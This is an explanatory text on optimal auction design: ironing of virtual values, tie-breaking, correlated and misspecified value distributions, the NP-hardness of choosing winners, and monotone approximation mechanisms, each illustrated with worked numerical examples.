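| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 ÷ 0.1 = 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 ÷ 0.1 = −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 |

The virtual values of 10, 3 and 2 are therefore 10, −4 and 1.75. Elkind's *Designing And Learning Optimal Finite Support Auctions* gives a formula that produces the same numbers. It is the usual formula with the discount multiplied by the gap to the next higher possible value. For a value of 3, the gap is 7 and the discount is 7·0.1/0.1 = 7, so the virtual value is 3 − 7 = −4. Cutting the price from 10 to 3 gains the seller 3 from a buyer with value 3 but loses 7 on an equally likely buyer who would have paid 10.

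Suppose two such bidders report 2 and 3. If the seller compares these virtual values, the bidder who reports 2 wins. A bidder with value 3 would then do better to report 2, so the auction isn't truthful.

Myerson's solution is called ironing. A price of 3 sells with probability 0.2 and brings expected revenue of 0.6. The seller can keep the same probability of sale and raise expected revenue to 1.11 by choosing the price at random, 10 with probability 8/9 and 2 with probability 1/9. By changing these odds, the seller can reach any point on the straight line between the revenue from a price of 10 and the revenue from a price of 2. The ironed revenue curve replaces the dip with this line. Lecture notes from Brown University define it as the smallest concave curve that is never below the original, where concave means that the slope never rises from left to right.

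The line rises by 1 while the probability of a sale rises by 0.9, so its slope is 1.11. This slope is the ironed virtual value of both 2 and 3, and it equals the average of 1.75 and −4, weighted by the probabilities of 3 and 2. The ironed virtual values of 10, 3 and 2 are 10, 1.11 and 1.11, so they never fall as the value rises.

Bulow and Roberts give an example with a shop that has 20 units to sell to 100 customers. The 20 customers with the highest values have values from 100 down to 60, and the rest have values from 60 down to 20. A price of 60 sells all 20 units for 1,200. The shop earns more by offering a choice between a guaranteed unit for 65 and a one-in-three chance to buy one for 55. The top 15 customers take the guaranteed unit, and the next 15 take the chance at the remaining five. Revenue is 15·65 + 5·55 = 1,250. The customer with value 70 is indifferent between the two offers,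 since both give an average profit of 5.

The seller can't do better than ironing. Any monotone allocation rule amounts to offering each buyer a random price, so a buyer's average payment is an average of points on the revenue curve. The ironed curve is never lower than the original, so expected revenue can't be higher than the expected ironed virtual surplus. The two are equal if the mechanism never uses a price in the dip, which here means never using 3. Serving the feasible set with the highest ironed virtual surplus maximizes this upper limit, and treating buyers with values 2 and 3 alike avoids the price of 3, so revenue reaches the limit.

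### Breaking ties

Ties almost never happen with continuous regular distributions, but they are common after ironing. Two bidders with the distribution above tie at 1.11 whenever neither has a value of 10, which happens 81% of the time.

The seller can break ties by tossing a coin, in which case the winner of a tie at 1.11 pays 2. A bidder who reports 10 against a rival who reports 2 or 3 pays 6. By reporting 2 instead, that bidder would have an even chance of buying at 2, for an average profit of 4, so the seller has to leave them that much profit when they report 10. If both report 10, the winner pays 10. Expected revenue is 0.81·2 + 0.18·6 + 0.01·10 = 2.80.

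The seller could also always break ties in favour of bidder 1. Bidder 1 then pays only 2 when the rival's value is 2 or 3, but bidder 2 must report 10 to win, and then pays 10. Expected revenue is again 2.80. Bulow and Roberts suggest awarding the object to the tied buyer whose name comes first in the alphabet.

If a bidder with value 3 always beats a bidder with value 2, the auction is truthful, but the seller is now using 3 as a price, and revenue falls to 2.34 even with the highest payments that keep the auction truthful. If the bidder with value 2 always wins instead, the auction isn't truthful. Using the raw virtual values would seem to give revenue of 3.30, but no truthful mechanism can earn that much.

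Skreta (2007), in *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions*, also warns that breaking ties inconsistently can make the auction untruthful. Elkind prefers a fixed order to a coin toss, because a seller who carelessly charged every bidder their average payment would take money from those who lost the toss. Hartline's version avoids this by charging the winner the full price and the losers nothing.

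### Other kinds of distribution

Myerson's assumption of a positive density often fails in practice, because real bids usually come in whole cents and a distribution estimated from past sales may have gaps. Skreta points out that Myerson's own ironing method doesn't work in such cases, because it needs a distribution function that is strictly increasing over the whole range.

Elkind adapted the auction to buyers whose values come from a finite list and showed that the seller can compute it in polynomial time. As *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments* (2016) notes, each buyer's ironed virtual values depend only on that buyer's distribution, so the seller can compute them one buyer at a time.

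Elkind's proof compared the auction only with others that are truthful in dominant strategies. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, show that the auction is also optimal among lotteries that need only be truthful in the Bayesian sense. They write the seller's problem as a linear program, and the virtual values appear in its solution without anyone having to guess them. Their method extends to more complicated limits on service, such as those of a pipe network that carries customers' gas. In such settings, the best auction may have to use lotteries.

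*Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) describes a version of ironing, developed by Monteiro and Svaiter in 2010, that applies to any distribution. It gives the optimal auction in principle, but in general the seller would have to solve infinitely many optimization problems to run it.

### When values are related

Myerson's theorem also requires independent values. In his example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, usually the same one, and the seller earns 70 by using side bets.

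Suppose the seller ignored the connection between the bidders' values. Each bidder, taken alone, is equally likely to have a value of 10 or 100. A value of 100 has a virtual value of 100, and a value of 10 has a virtual value of 10 − 90 = −80. Myerson's auction would therefore sell only to a bidder who reports 100, at a price of 100. At least one bidder has a value of 100 two times out of three, so the auction would earn 66⅔ on average.

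The side bets add 3⅓ to this, but only because the seller sometimes pays the bidders. When both report 10, the seller gives one bidder 15 and the other 5 plus the object. Myerson shows that if the seller may never pay a bidder, no auction earns more than 66⅔ in this example.

The scheme is also risky for bidders, since one with value 10 may have to pay 30 and get nothing. A risk-averse bidder might refuse to take part, and Myerson notes that the best auction for such bidders might be less extreme. A seller who had to guarantee that no honest bidder ever loses money could not charge this 30.

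Myerson expected side bets to work in many cases where buyers' values are related. According to *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* (Adamczyk, Borodin and colleagues, 2015), Crémer and McLean worked out in 1988 exactly which distributions let the seller collect the full value from buyers who are willing to take part as long as they don't lose on average. Adamczyk and colleagues measure revenue against the best auction in which a buyer who bids honestly never loses money.

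### When the seller has the wrong distribution

Even with independent values, the seller needs to know each buyer's distribution. If the seller gets a distribution wrong, revenue can fall below that of a much simpler auction. Suppose the values of A and B are both uniform on 0 to 100, but the seller believes that B's is uniform on 0 to 200. B then faces a reserve price of 100 and never buys. A pays 50 half the time, so the seller earns 25 on average. A second-price auction with no reserve would have earned 33.33, and an optimal auction based on the right distributions would have earned 41.67. Myerson gave the usual warning, "garbage-in, garbage-out", but he thought that a seller who used models carefully could still raise average revenue.

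*Ironing in the Dark* (2015) points out that when bidders are identical and their distribution is regular, the seller only needs to know the best reserve price to run the optimal auction. If the distribution is irregular, the seller also needs to know which ranges of values to iron. Elkind considers a seller who knows which values are possible but not how likely they are. This seller can find the best auction by trying out candidates and comparing their average revenue, using only a polynomial number of comparisons. The method assumes that bidders don't change their bids to influence later auctions.

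A seller may also have data on only some of the bids. The records of a second-price auction, for example, may show only the price paid, which is the second-highest value if there is no reserve. Many different value distributions could have produced the same prices. Tang and Wang look for the auction with the highest guaranteed revenue, meaning the least it could earn under any distributions that fit the data. They assume that buyers' values are independent but allow their distributions to differ.

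If the seller knows only the distribution of the highest value, the best choice is a single take-it-or-leave-it price. If the seller knows only the distribution of the second-highest value, a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve guarantees at least 0.586 of the highest revenue that any auction can guarantee. It achieves the highest guarantee if the value distribution that identical bidders would need to produce the data is regular above the reserve. When that distribution needs ironing, Myerson's auction for it can earn less from other buyers who fit the same data. In some of Tang and Wang's examples, the second-price auction with a reserve gives the best possible guarantee and Myerson's auction does not.

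## When choosing the winners is computationally hard

To run Myerson's auction, the seller computes the buyers' virtual values, chooses the winners and works out what each winner pays. Virtual values are usually easy to compute. Payments are not much harder than choosing the winners, because the seller finds each winner's payment by choosing winners again without that buyer. The auction is therefore practical whenever the seller can quickly find the feasible set of buyers with the highest total virtual value.

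### Virtual values and payments

Myerson called it straightforward to iron a buyer's virtual values and to measure the area under the buyer's curve to get the payment. Both computations deal with one buyer at a time. He did not list choosing the winner, since with one object it takes only a comparison.

Virtual values can still be hard to find if the seller knows a distribution only indirectly. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, mention their earlier result about one buyer whose value for one item is the sum of many independent attribute values. Suppose a house has 40 features, and the buyer values each at one of two amounts. There are about a trillion combinations, and to find the probability that the buyer accepts a given price, the seller has to count the combinations that add up to at least that price. Finding the best mechanism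 is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The difficulty disappears if the seller has a list of the possible total values and their probabilities.

Computing the payments takes one extra search for each winner, so a sale with 100 winners takes 101 searches. The seller can also find a winner's payment by varying that winner's report. If reports are whole numbers up to a million, the seller can find the lowest winning report in about 20 searches by halving the range each time. Either way, if choosing the winners takes polynomial time, so does the whole auction.

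The difficulty of choosing the winners depends on how the seller describes which sets of buyers can be served together. A seller with a list of every feasible set could compute each set's total and keep the best, in time proportional to the length of the list. But such lists are usually far too long, so sellers use a short rule instead, such as "one buyer per seat". The question is then whether they can find the best set without listing them all.

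### Limits that are easy to handle

| Limit on service | Example | Finding the best set |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer | A painting | Compare the virtual values |
| At most k buyers | Identical tickets | Sort and take the top k |
| A matroid | At most 3 licences per region and 8 in total | Greedy |
| Two matroids at once | One customer per tutor and one per room | Polynomial time, using swaps |
| A total capacity (knapsack) | Advertisements in a 60-second break | NP-hard, but a fast method comes as close as the seller likes |
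| Three or more matroids at once | One customer per tutor, room and instrument | NP-hard, even to guarantee 99% of the best total |
| One fixed bundle per buyer | Flight legs | NP-hard, and harder to approximate as the bundles grow |

Greedy selection works in a matroid because a mistake would contradict the definition of a matroid. Suppose it picks buyers with virtual values 10, 8 and 5, and some other feasible set has 9, 8 and 6. By the definition, one of the other set's three buyers could be added to the first two greedy picks. That buyer's virtual value is at least 6, so the greedy method would have taken them before reaching the buyer with 5. The same argument shows that the greedy set is at least as good in every position, from the highest virtual value down.

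The tutoring agency can serve only one customer per tutor and one per room. Each limit alone gives a matroid, but the two together do not. Suppose buyer 3 wants tutor a in room b and has a virtual value of 10. Buyer 1 wants tutor a in another room, buyer 2 wants room b with another tutor, and each has a virtual value of 9. Taking the highest virtual value first means serving only buyer 3, for a total of 10, when serving buyers 1 and 2 would give 18.

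Gupta and Nagarajan (2013) bound such losses in *A Stochastic Probing Problem with Applications*. When feasible sets must be independent in each of k matroids, greedy selection gets at least 1/k of the best total. For two matroids that is 1/2, close to the 10/18 (about 0.56) in the example.

The agency can improve a set of winners by swapping customers in and out. Each customer in one set of winners shares a tutor or a room with at most two customers in any other set. The customers who appear in only one of the two sets therefore form separate chains and rings, in which customers from the two sets alternate. If the current winners are not the best, swapping along at least one chain or ring raises the total, and a computer can find such a swap in polynomial time. If buyer 3 is the only current winner, the swap removes buyer 3 and adds buyers 1 and 2. Similar but more complicated swaps work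 for the intersection of any two matroids. *Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) lists matroids, matchings and intersections of two matroids among the constraints for which its mechanisms run in polynomial time.

So a limit can defeat the greedy method and still be easy.

### A limited capacity

Suppose a broadcaster has a 60-second break and three advertisers. One needs 40 seconds and has a virtual value of 50. The other two need 30 seconds each and have virtual values of 45 and 40. Choosing the advertiser with the highest virtual value first gives a total of 50, but the two shorter advertisements together give 85. This is a knapsack problem, and Agarwal, Ghuge and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Bandit Learning for Monotone Stochastic Optimization*, give knapsack as a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

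The broadcaster can still find the winners quickly. For every length from 0 to 60 seconds, a computer can record the highest total virtual value that fits, and update the record as it considers each advertiser. A hundred advertisers take about 6,000 steps. The method becomes slow only when the sizes are numbers with many digits. A 30-digit capacity is short to write down, but the record would need about 10³⁰ entries.

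Even then, the seller can get as close to the best total as they like by rounding the virtual values. Suppose there are 100 buyers, each of whom would fit alone, and the seller will accept a loss of 1%. The seller rounds each virtual value down to a multiple of 1/10,000 of the highest one. The rounding costs at most 1/10,000 of the highest virtual value per buyer, so at most 1% of it in total, and the best set is worth at least as much as the highest single buyer. There are now at most a million possible rounded totals. For each, the computer records the smallest capacity that achieves it, which takes about 100 million steps. The work grows in proportion to the accuracy, so halving the permitted loss doubles it. (A seller who rounds also has to keep the allocation rule monotone, or buyers will have reason to lie.)

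### Buyers who want bundles

Suppose there is one copy of each item and each buyer wants one fixed bundle, which the seller knows. The seller can serve two buyers together only if their bundles share no items. Choosing the best group of buyers to serve is called weighted set packing.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, illustrates hard problems with the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. This search becomes an auction if each user is a buyer and each pair of users who aren't friends is an item. Each buyer wants the items for all the pairs they belong to, and has a virtual value of 1 for getting them all. Two buyers want the same item exactly when they aren't friends, so the best set of winners is the largest group of mutual friends. A seller who could always choose the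 best winners quickly could therefore find such groups quickly, and nobody knows how to do that much faster than by checking every possible group.

These bundles can be enormous, but the problem is NP-hard even when each has only three items. If every bundle has one item, the seller gives each item to the buyer with the highest virtual value. If bundles have at most two items, swapping finds the best set of winners. The tutoring agency has three-item bundles if each customer also wants a particular instrument, and the agency can use each instrument only once. A customer may then share an item with each of three customers in another set of winners, so the chains of swaps branch, and improving the total may require changing many customers at once.

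Lee, Svensson and Thiery (2024) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Hardness for k-Set Packing and k-Matroid Intersection* that, for bundles of three, it is NP-hard for a seller to guarantee more than 97/98 of the best total. Greedy selection guarantees 1/3, and the best method, from *A (3/2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing* (2026), guarantees just under 2/3.

*Near Optimal Hardness of Approximating k-CSP* (2025) gives the strongest limit for bundles of k items. When k is large enough, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 8/k of the best total. The same limit holds for intersections of k matroids. If the theorem applies at k = 800, the limit there is about 1%. The theorem assumes that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, have no fast randomized method that is nearly always right. This is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, which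 rules out only fast methods that use no randomness. Most researchers believe both.

The proof builds on that of Lee and colleagues, who reached 12/k. They start with a puzzle that has many variables, each with R possible values, and many constraints on six variables each. It is hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints from one in which no choice satisfies more than about a 2/R share of them.

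The sale built from the puzzle has one buyer for each way of satisfying each constraint. Each variable has its own R-by-R grid of items, and a buyer wants the items along one line in each of six grids. The line's slope represents the variable's value, and its height identifies the constraint. Because R is prime and lines that leave the top of the grid re-enter at the bottom, two lines with the same slope and different heights never meet, and two lines with different slopes cross at exactly one item. On a 3-by-3 grid with positions numbered from 0, the line with slope 1 and height 0 runs through (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The line with slope 2 and height 1 runs through (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), so they cross at (2,2).

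Buyers who disagree about a variable therefore want the same item, so the seller can serve only one of them. Any set of winners agrees on every variable, and its size equals the number of constraints satisfied. A seller who could tell whether the best set of winners is large or small could also tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Each bundle has k = 6R items, so a share of 2/R equals 12/k.

This limit cannot be much stronger. Lee and colleagues cite a method that guarantees 3/(k + 1) of the largest possible number of buyers, and greedy selection guarantees 1/k for any virtual values. So for large bundles, the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

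### Why maximizing revenue is just as hard

The same hardness holds when the seller cares about average revenue over random values, not only when the virtual values are given as fixed numbers.

Take any set-packing problem with n buyers, where serving buyer i is worth a whole number wᵢ, the buyer's weight. Now suppose that buyer i's value is uniform between wᵢ and wᵢ + ε, where ε is tiny. The virtual value is

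φ(v) = v − (wᵢ + ε − v) = 2v − wᵢ − ε.

Buyer i's virtual value ranges from wᵢ − ε at the lowest possible value to wᵢ + ε at the highest, so it is always within ε of the weight wᵢ. The virtual surplus of any group of buyers is therefore within nε of the group's total weight.

If ε is 1/(3n), every group's virtual surplus is within 1/3 of its total weight. If two groups have different total weights, the weights differ by at least 1, so the heavier group always has the higher virtual surplus. Myerson's auction therefore serves a group with the highest possible weight, whatever the buyers report. Anyone who could run the auction in polynomial time could solve the packing problem by entering made-up reports.

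Approximating the optimal revenue is also hard. Let W be the highest total weight of any feasible set. The optimal revenue is at least W, because the seller could offer each buyer i in that set a price of wᵢ, and all would accept. A mechanism that earns a fraction α of the optimum therefore earns at least αW on average. Revenue equals virtual surplus on average, so the winners' average total weight is at least αW − 1/3. Running the mechanism many times on random values and keeping the heaviest set would solve the packing problem to within almost the same fraction. So the limit of about 8/k applies to revenue as well, for any polynomial-time mechanism, including one that only posts prices.

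The limit includes the bidders' computations as well as the seller's. Daskalakis and colleagues set the same condition in their work on auctions of several items, because otherwise a seller could leave the hard computations to the bidders and still call the auction fast.

In these sales the seller knows almost exactly what each buyer would pay, so private information contributes very little to the difficulty. A seller who wanted to maximize welfare, or who knew every value exactly, would have to solve the same packing problem.

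### What NP-hardness leaves open

Choosing the winners is easy in some sales, even when buyers want bundles. Suppose an airline has one seat on each leg of a route from Chicago to New York, London and Paris, and each buyer wants one or more consecutive legs. The airline can work along the route, finding the highest total virtual value up to each city. For London, it takes each buyer whose trip ends there and adds their virtual value to the best total up to the city where their trip starts. It then picks the highest of these sums and the best total up to New York. The airline considers each buyer only once, however long their trip. The problem becomes hard again if buyers can combine legs from all over a network.

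Sellers can also use general-purpose software for sales with less structure. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-hard problems, including mixed-integer programming. Choosing the winners can be written as a mixed-integer program in which each buyer has a variable that is 1 if they win and 0 if they lose. For each item, the variables of the buyers who want it can add up to at most 1.

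The software typically begins by letting buyers win fractions of their bundles, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the total virtual value. Suppose three buyers want {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each with a virtual value of 10. With fractions allowed, each buyer wins half a bundle, for a total of 15. The software then considers whether the first buyer wins. If so, the others are shut out and the total is 10. If not, the other two both want c, so the total is at most 10 even with fractions. The search ends after two branches, so the software doesn't have to check all eight possible groups of winners. In bad cases, the number of branches can still grow exponentially.

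An exact algorithm can take exponential time and still be faster than checking every group of buyers. For Subset Sum, the special case of knapsack in which every buyer's virtual value equals their size, the best known algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n buyers. With 60 buyers, that is about a billion steps, which would take around a second on a machine that would need 36 years to check every group.

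All these hardness results also rest on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a basic NP-hard problem about whether a logical formula can be made true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial, so it does not contradict P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat existing software for such formulas.

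Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about algebraic formulas. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", while Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

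Knowing whether P equals NP would not settle what a seller can do in practice. Computational Complexity points out that if P = NP, the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use, and if P ≠ NP, existing software could still handle the cases people care about.

### Selling several items to one buyer

Finding the best way to sell several different items to a single buyer is also hard, even though the seller has no packing problem. Daskalakis and colleagues study a seller with one copy of each item and a buyer whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it. The item values are independent, and each is one of two known numbers. They prove that no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can find and run the best mechanism unless such methods also exist for #P-hard counting problems.

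One source of trouble is that no simple pricing rule is always best. They show this with three small examples, the first two from Hart and Nisan:

- If each of two items is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling them separately earns 2 at most. Offering only the pair, at a price of 3, earns 2.25.
- If each is worth 0 or 1, selling the pair earns at most 0.75, and selling the items separately earns 1.
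- If one item is worth 1 or 2 and the other 1 or 3, the best menu has two options. The buyer can have both items for 4, or pay 2.5 for the first item and a coin toss for the second.

The last menu earns 2.625 on average, compared with 2.5 from selling each item at its own best price. The coin toss lets the seller make an offer that appeals to a buyer with values 2 and 1 without tempting a buyer with values 2 and 3 to give up the full pair.

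The other difficulty is the number of possible kinds of buyer. If each of 50 items can have one of two values to a buyer, there are 2⁵⁰ kinds, about a million billion, and the seller has to decide what each kind would get and pay. Methods for finding the best mechanism take time polynomial in the number of kinds, so they are fast only when there are few.

Cai and colleagues found that maximizing revenue can be hard even when the list is short. They consider a single buyer who values an extra item less the more items they already have. Under an assumption similar to the one for set packing, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any reasonable fraction of the optimal revenue from such a buyer. They call the hardness that Daskalakis and colleagues found "completely different" because it comes from the length of the list.

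The lists are much shorter for single-parameter buyers. For fifty buyers with two possible values each, the seller needs a table of only 100 virtual values. The buyers could report 2⁵⁰ different combinations of values, but the seller has to choose winners only for the combination they actually report.

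## Keeping the auction but approximating the choice of winners

A seller who cannot find the best set of winners in reasonable time can use a fast algorithm to find a good one and keep the rest of Myerson's auction, so each winner still pays the lowest report that would have won. If the algorithm is monotone and always achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible virtual surplus, the auction earns at least a fraction α of the optimal revenue.

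### Why the fraction carries over to revenue

A truthful mechanism's average revenue equals the average virtual surplus of the buyers it serves. Myerson's auction always achieves the highest virtual surplus, and the algorithm finds at least α times that amount for every combination of reports, so its average revenue is at least α times that of Myerson's auction. The guarantee only needs to hold on average, so an algorithm that does badly on rare reports can still earn a fraction α of the optimum.

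With regular distributions, an algorithm that is monotone in virtual values is also monotone in reports, and Myerson's lemma supplies the payments.

The seller does have to use the right payment rule. In the exact auction, a winner's payment also equals the harm they do to the others, measured in virtual values and converted back into a value. That shortcut can fail when the choice of winners is only approximate. In the example of two flights with one seat left on each, suppose buyer 1 wants both legs and has a value uniform on 0 to 300. The virtual values are 100 for buyer 1 and 90 for each of the other two, and the seller picks the highest first. Buyer 1 wins with a value of 200. Without buyer 1, the other two would have contributed 180, so the harm-based payment would be 240. But buyer 1 only needed a virtual value of 90 to win, so the correct payment is 195. Chekuri and Gamzu (2009),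 in *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing*, warn more generally that an approximation algorithm combined with harm-based payments may not be truthful.

With ironing, as Chawla and Sivan note in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, the algorithm must also treat all the values in an ironed stretch alike, as Myerson's auction does when it breaks ties. An algorithm that uses only the ironed virtual values meets this condition automatically, because all the values in the stretch have the same ironed virtual value.

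### When a higher report loses

Many good approximation algorithms are not monotone. For example, in the rounding scheme for a limited capacity, the seller rounds virtual values to multiples of a fraction of the highest one. If the buyer with the highest virtual value raises their report, the seller rounds everyone else's virtual values differently.

Suppose a broadcaster has a 60-second break and five advertisers, and the step is one tenth of the highest virtual value. Advertiser 1 first has a virtual value of 100, then raises it to 112 by reporting a higher value.

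| Advertiser | Seconds | Virtual value | Steps when advertiser 1 has 100 | Steps when advertiser 1 has 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 or 112 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 79 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 | 69 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 69 | 6 | 6 |

At first, advertisers 1 and 2 have 20 steps together and beat the other three, who have 19. When advertiser 1 reports more, the step size grows from 10 to 11.2, and advertiser 2 drops to 8 steps. The pair now has 18 steps and loses to the other three, who still have 19. Because advertiser 1 can lose by reporting more, no payments can make this rule truthful.

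An exercise from the University of Frankfurt asks students to find such an example and then to prove that a step fixed in advance makes the scheme monotone. With a fixed step, a winner who raises their report can only raise their own rounded value. The total for every set that includes them rises by the same amount and the other totals don't change, so they keep winning. But no single fixed step works in general, because a step that is too large rounds every virtual value down to zero, and one that is too small makes the computation take too long.

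Briest, Krysta and Vöcking found a way around this in 2005, and the journal version is *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design* (2011). The seller runs the scheme once for each step size in a fixed list, where each size is twice the one before. In each run, the seller caps every virtual value at a fixed number of steps, which keeps the computation short. The winners are the set with the highest rounded total across all the runs.

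To see why this is monotone, suppose a winner raises their report. In a run that had chosen them, the total can't fall. In a run that had left them out, the total can rise only if the run switches to a set that includes them. So the set with the highest total still includes that buyer, as long as the seller breaks ties in a fixed way.

The seller can skip most of the list, because with a tiny step the caps keep the total too low to win, and with a huge one everything rounds to zero. Chekuri and Gamzu's version of the algorithm tries a number of step sizes that grows only with the logarithm of n/ε, where n is the number of buyers and ε is the permitted loss. With a hundred buyers and a permitted loss of 1%, it needs about two dozen runs.

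In the example, with steps of 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and so on and a cap of ten steps, advertiser 1 now loses with a virtual value of 100 or 112. They win from 128 upwards if ties go to the other three, whereas an exact search would let them win from 117. When they win, they pay the value that corresponds to a virtual value of 128.

*A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (2019) uses the same idea to decide which data centre tenants to pay for cutting electricity use in an emergency. *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2023) extends such truthful schemes to selling identical units to a wider class of buyers when the goal is welfare. It also describes an artificial goal for which a fast algorithm always gets half of the optimum, but no fast truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction.

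### Filling several breaks one after another

A procedure that uses a monotone algorithm as one step may not be monotone itself. Chekuri and Gamzu show this with a rule for filling one advertising break. The seller makes one list of ads by choosing those with the highest virtual values first and another by choosing those with the highest virtual values per second first, then airs the list with the higher total virtual value. This rule is monotone and gets at least half of the highest possible total.

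Now suppose the broadcaster has two 60-second breaks and fills them in turn. Two advertisers each need 30 seconds and have a virtual value of 110. Two others each need the full 60 seconds and have a virtual value of 190. One needs 45 seconds and has a virtual value of 150, and the last needs 15 seconds and has a virtual value of 50. The first break goes to the two 30-second advertisements, for a total virtual value of 220. The second goes to the 45-second and 15-second ones, for 200.

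If the 15-second advertiser's virtual value rises to 60, it has the highest value per second and comes first on that list for the first break. Only one 30-second advertisement fits after it, for a total of 170, so the seller airs a 60-second advertisement worth 190 instead. The same thing happens in the second break, so the 15-second advertiser loses both times.

The problem is that a buyer who loses the first break can still influence who wins it. Chekuri and Gamzu call an algorithm loser-independent if a losing buyer who raises their report either becomes a winner or changes nothing. If the algorithm for a single break is monotone and loser-independent, filling the breaks in turn is monotone too. They prove that the scheme with many step sizes is loser-independent. Using it to fill the breaks in turn, with virtual values in place of values, gives a truthful auction that earns just under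 1/2 of the optimal revenue, or just under 0.63 if all the breaks are equally long.

### Ranking bundles by the square root of their size

The loss is much larger when buyers want bundles of many items. In 2002, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham published a simple rule for this case, designed to approximate the maximum welfare. The seller ranks the buyers by value divided by the square root of the number of items in their bundle, then goes down the list and serves every buyer whose items are all still available.

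The square-root rule is a compromise between ranking buyers by value and ranking them by value per item, both of which can do badly. Suppose there are 100 items. If the seller ranks by value, a buyer who offers 101 for everything beats 100 buyers who each offer 100 for a different item, so the seller gets about 1% of the best total. If the seller ranks by value per item, a buyer who offers 2 for one item beats a buyer who offers 199 for all 100, and the seller again gets about 1%. The square-root rule chooses the right winners in both cases.

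To maximize revenue, the seller drops buyers with negative virtual values and ranks the rest by virtual value divided by the square root of bundle size. A higher report can only move a buyer up the list, so the rule is monotone. With m items, the rule always gets at least 1/√m of the highest possible virtual surplus, so the auction earns at least 1/√m of the optimal revenue.

The proof compares each winner with the buyers in the best set whom that winner blocks. Suppose a winner has virtual value w and a bundle of s items. Each blocked buyer wants at least one of those items, and no two buyers in the best set share an item, so the winner blocks at most s of them. The winner ranked at least as high as each blocked buyer, so a blocked buyer with a bundle of t items has virtual value at most w·√t/√s. The blocked bundles contain at most m items in total, and the sum of the square roots of their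 sizes is largest when there are s bundles of m/s items each, which gives √(s·m). The blocked buyers' virtual values therefore add up to at most w·√m. Summing over all winners gives the result.

Suppose the virtual values on the two flights are again 100, 60 and 80, as in the example where Myerson's auction charged buyers 2 and 3 prices of 60 and 70. Buyer 1 wants two legs and scores 100/√2, or 70.7. Buyer 3 comes first with 80 and takes one leg, which blocks buyer 1, and buyer 2 takes the other. Buyer 3 needs a virtual value above 70.7 to win and so pays 85.4. Buyer 2 would win with any positive virtual value and pays the reserve price of 50. The total of 135.4 is slightly more than the 130 that Myerson's auction collects from the same reports, but the greedy rule cannot earn more on average. If the virtual values were 100, 70 and 70 instead, buyer 1 would win, for a total virtual value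 of 100 when 140 was possible. That is 0.714 of the best total, just above the guarantee of 0.707 for two items.

With 100 items, the guarantee is only 1/10. Hartline and Lucier (2018) note in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better worst-case fraction. Requiring truthfulness therefore doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee here, and the loss comes from the packing problem itself. For small bundles, the square-root rule also keeps the better guarantee of plain greedy selection, which is 1/k when bundles have at most k items.

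### Repairing an algorithm by redrawing reports

Finding a monotone algorithm takes ingenuity for each new kind of sale. In 2010, Hartline and Lucier gave a general method that lets a seller who knows the distributions of bidders' values turn any algorithm into a mechanism that is truthful in the Bayesian sense, with almost no loss of average welfare.

Leaving the algorithm unchanged and letting buyers adjust their bids can greatly reduce welfare, as an example from Hartline and Lucier shows. An algorithm sells one object to the highest bidder among those bidding at most 1/n², where n is the number of bidders, or to the highest bidder overall if nobody bids that low. Honest bids that low are rare, so when bids are honest the algorithm usually picks the buyer who values the object most. But if losers pay nothing and winners never pay more than their bid, nearly everyone bids 1/n². The object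 then goes to an arbitrary bidder, and welfare falls by a factor proportional to n.

Their repair works on one buyer at a time. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be 20, 60 or 100, and the algorithm serves them with probability 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, averaged over the other buyers' values. The chance of winning falls as the value rises from 60 to 100, so the algorithm is not monotone for this buyer. Whenever the buyer reports 60 or 100, the seller tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two values to enter into the algorithm. Both reports then win with probability 0.6, so the rule is monotone for this buyer.

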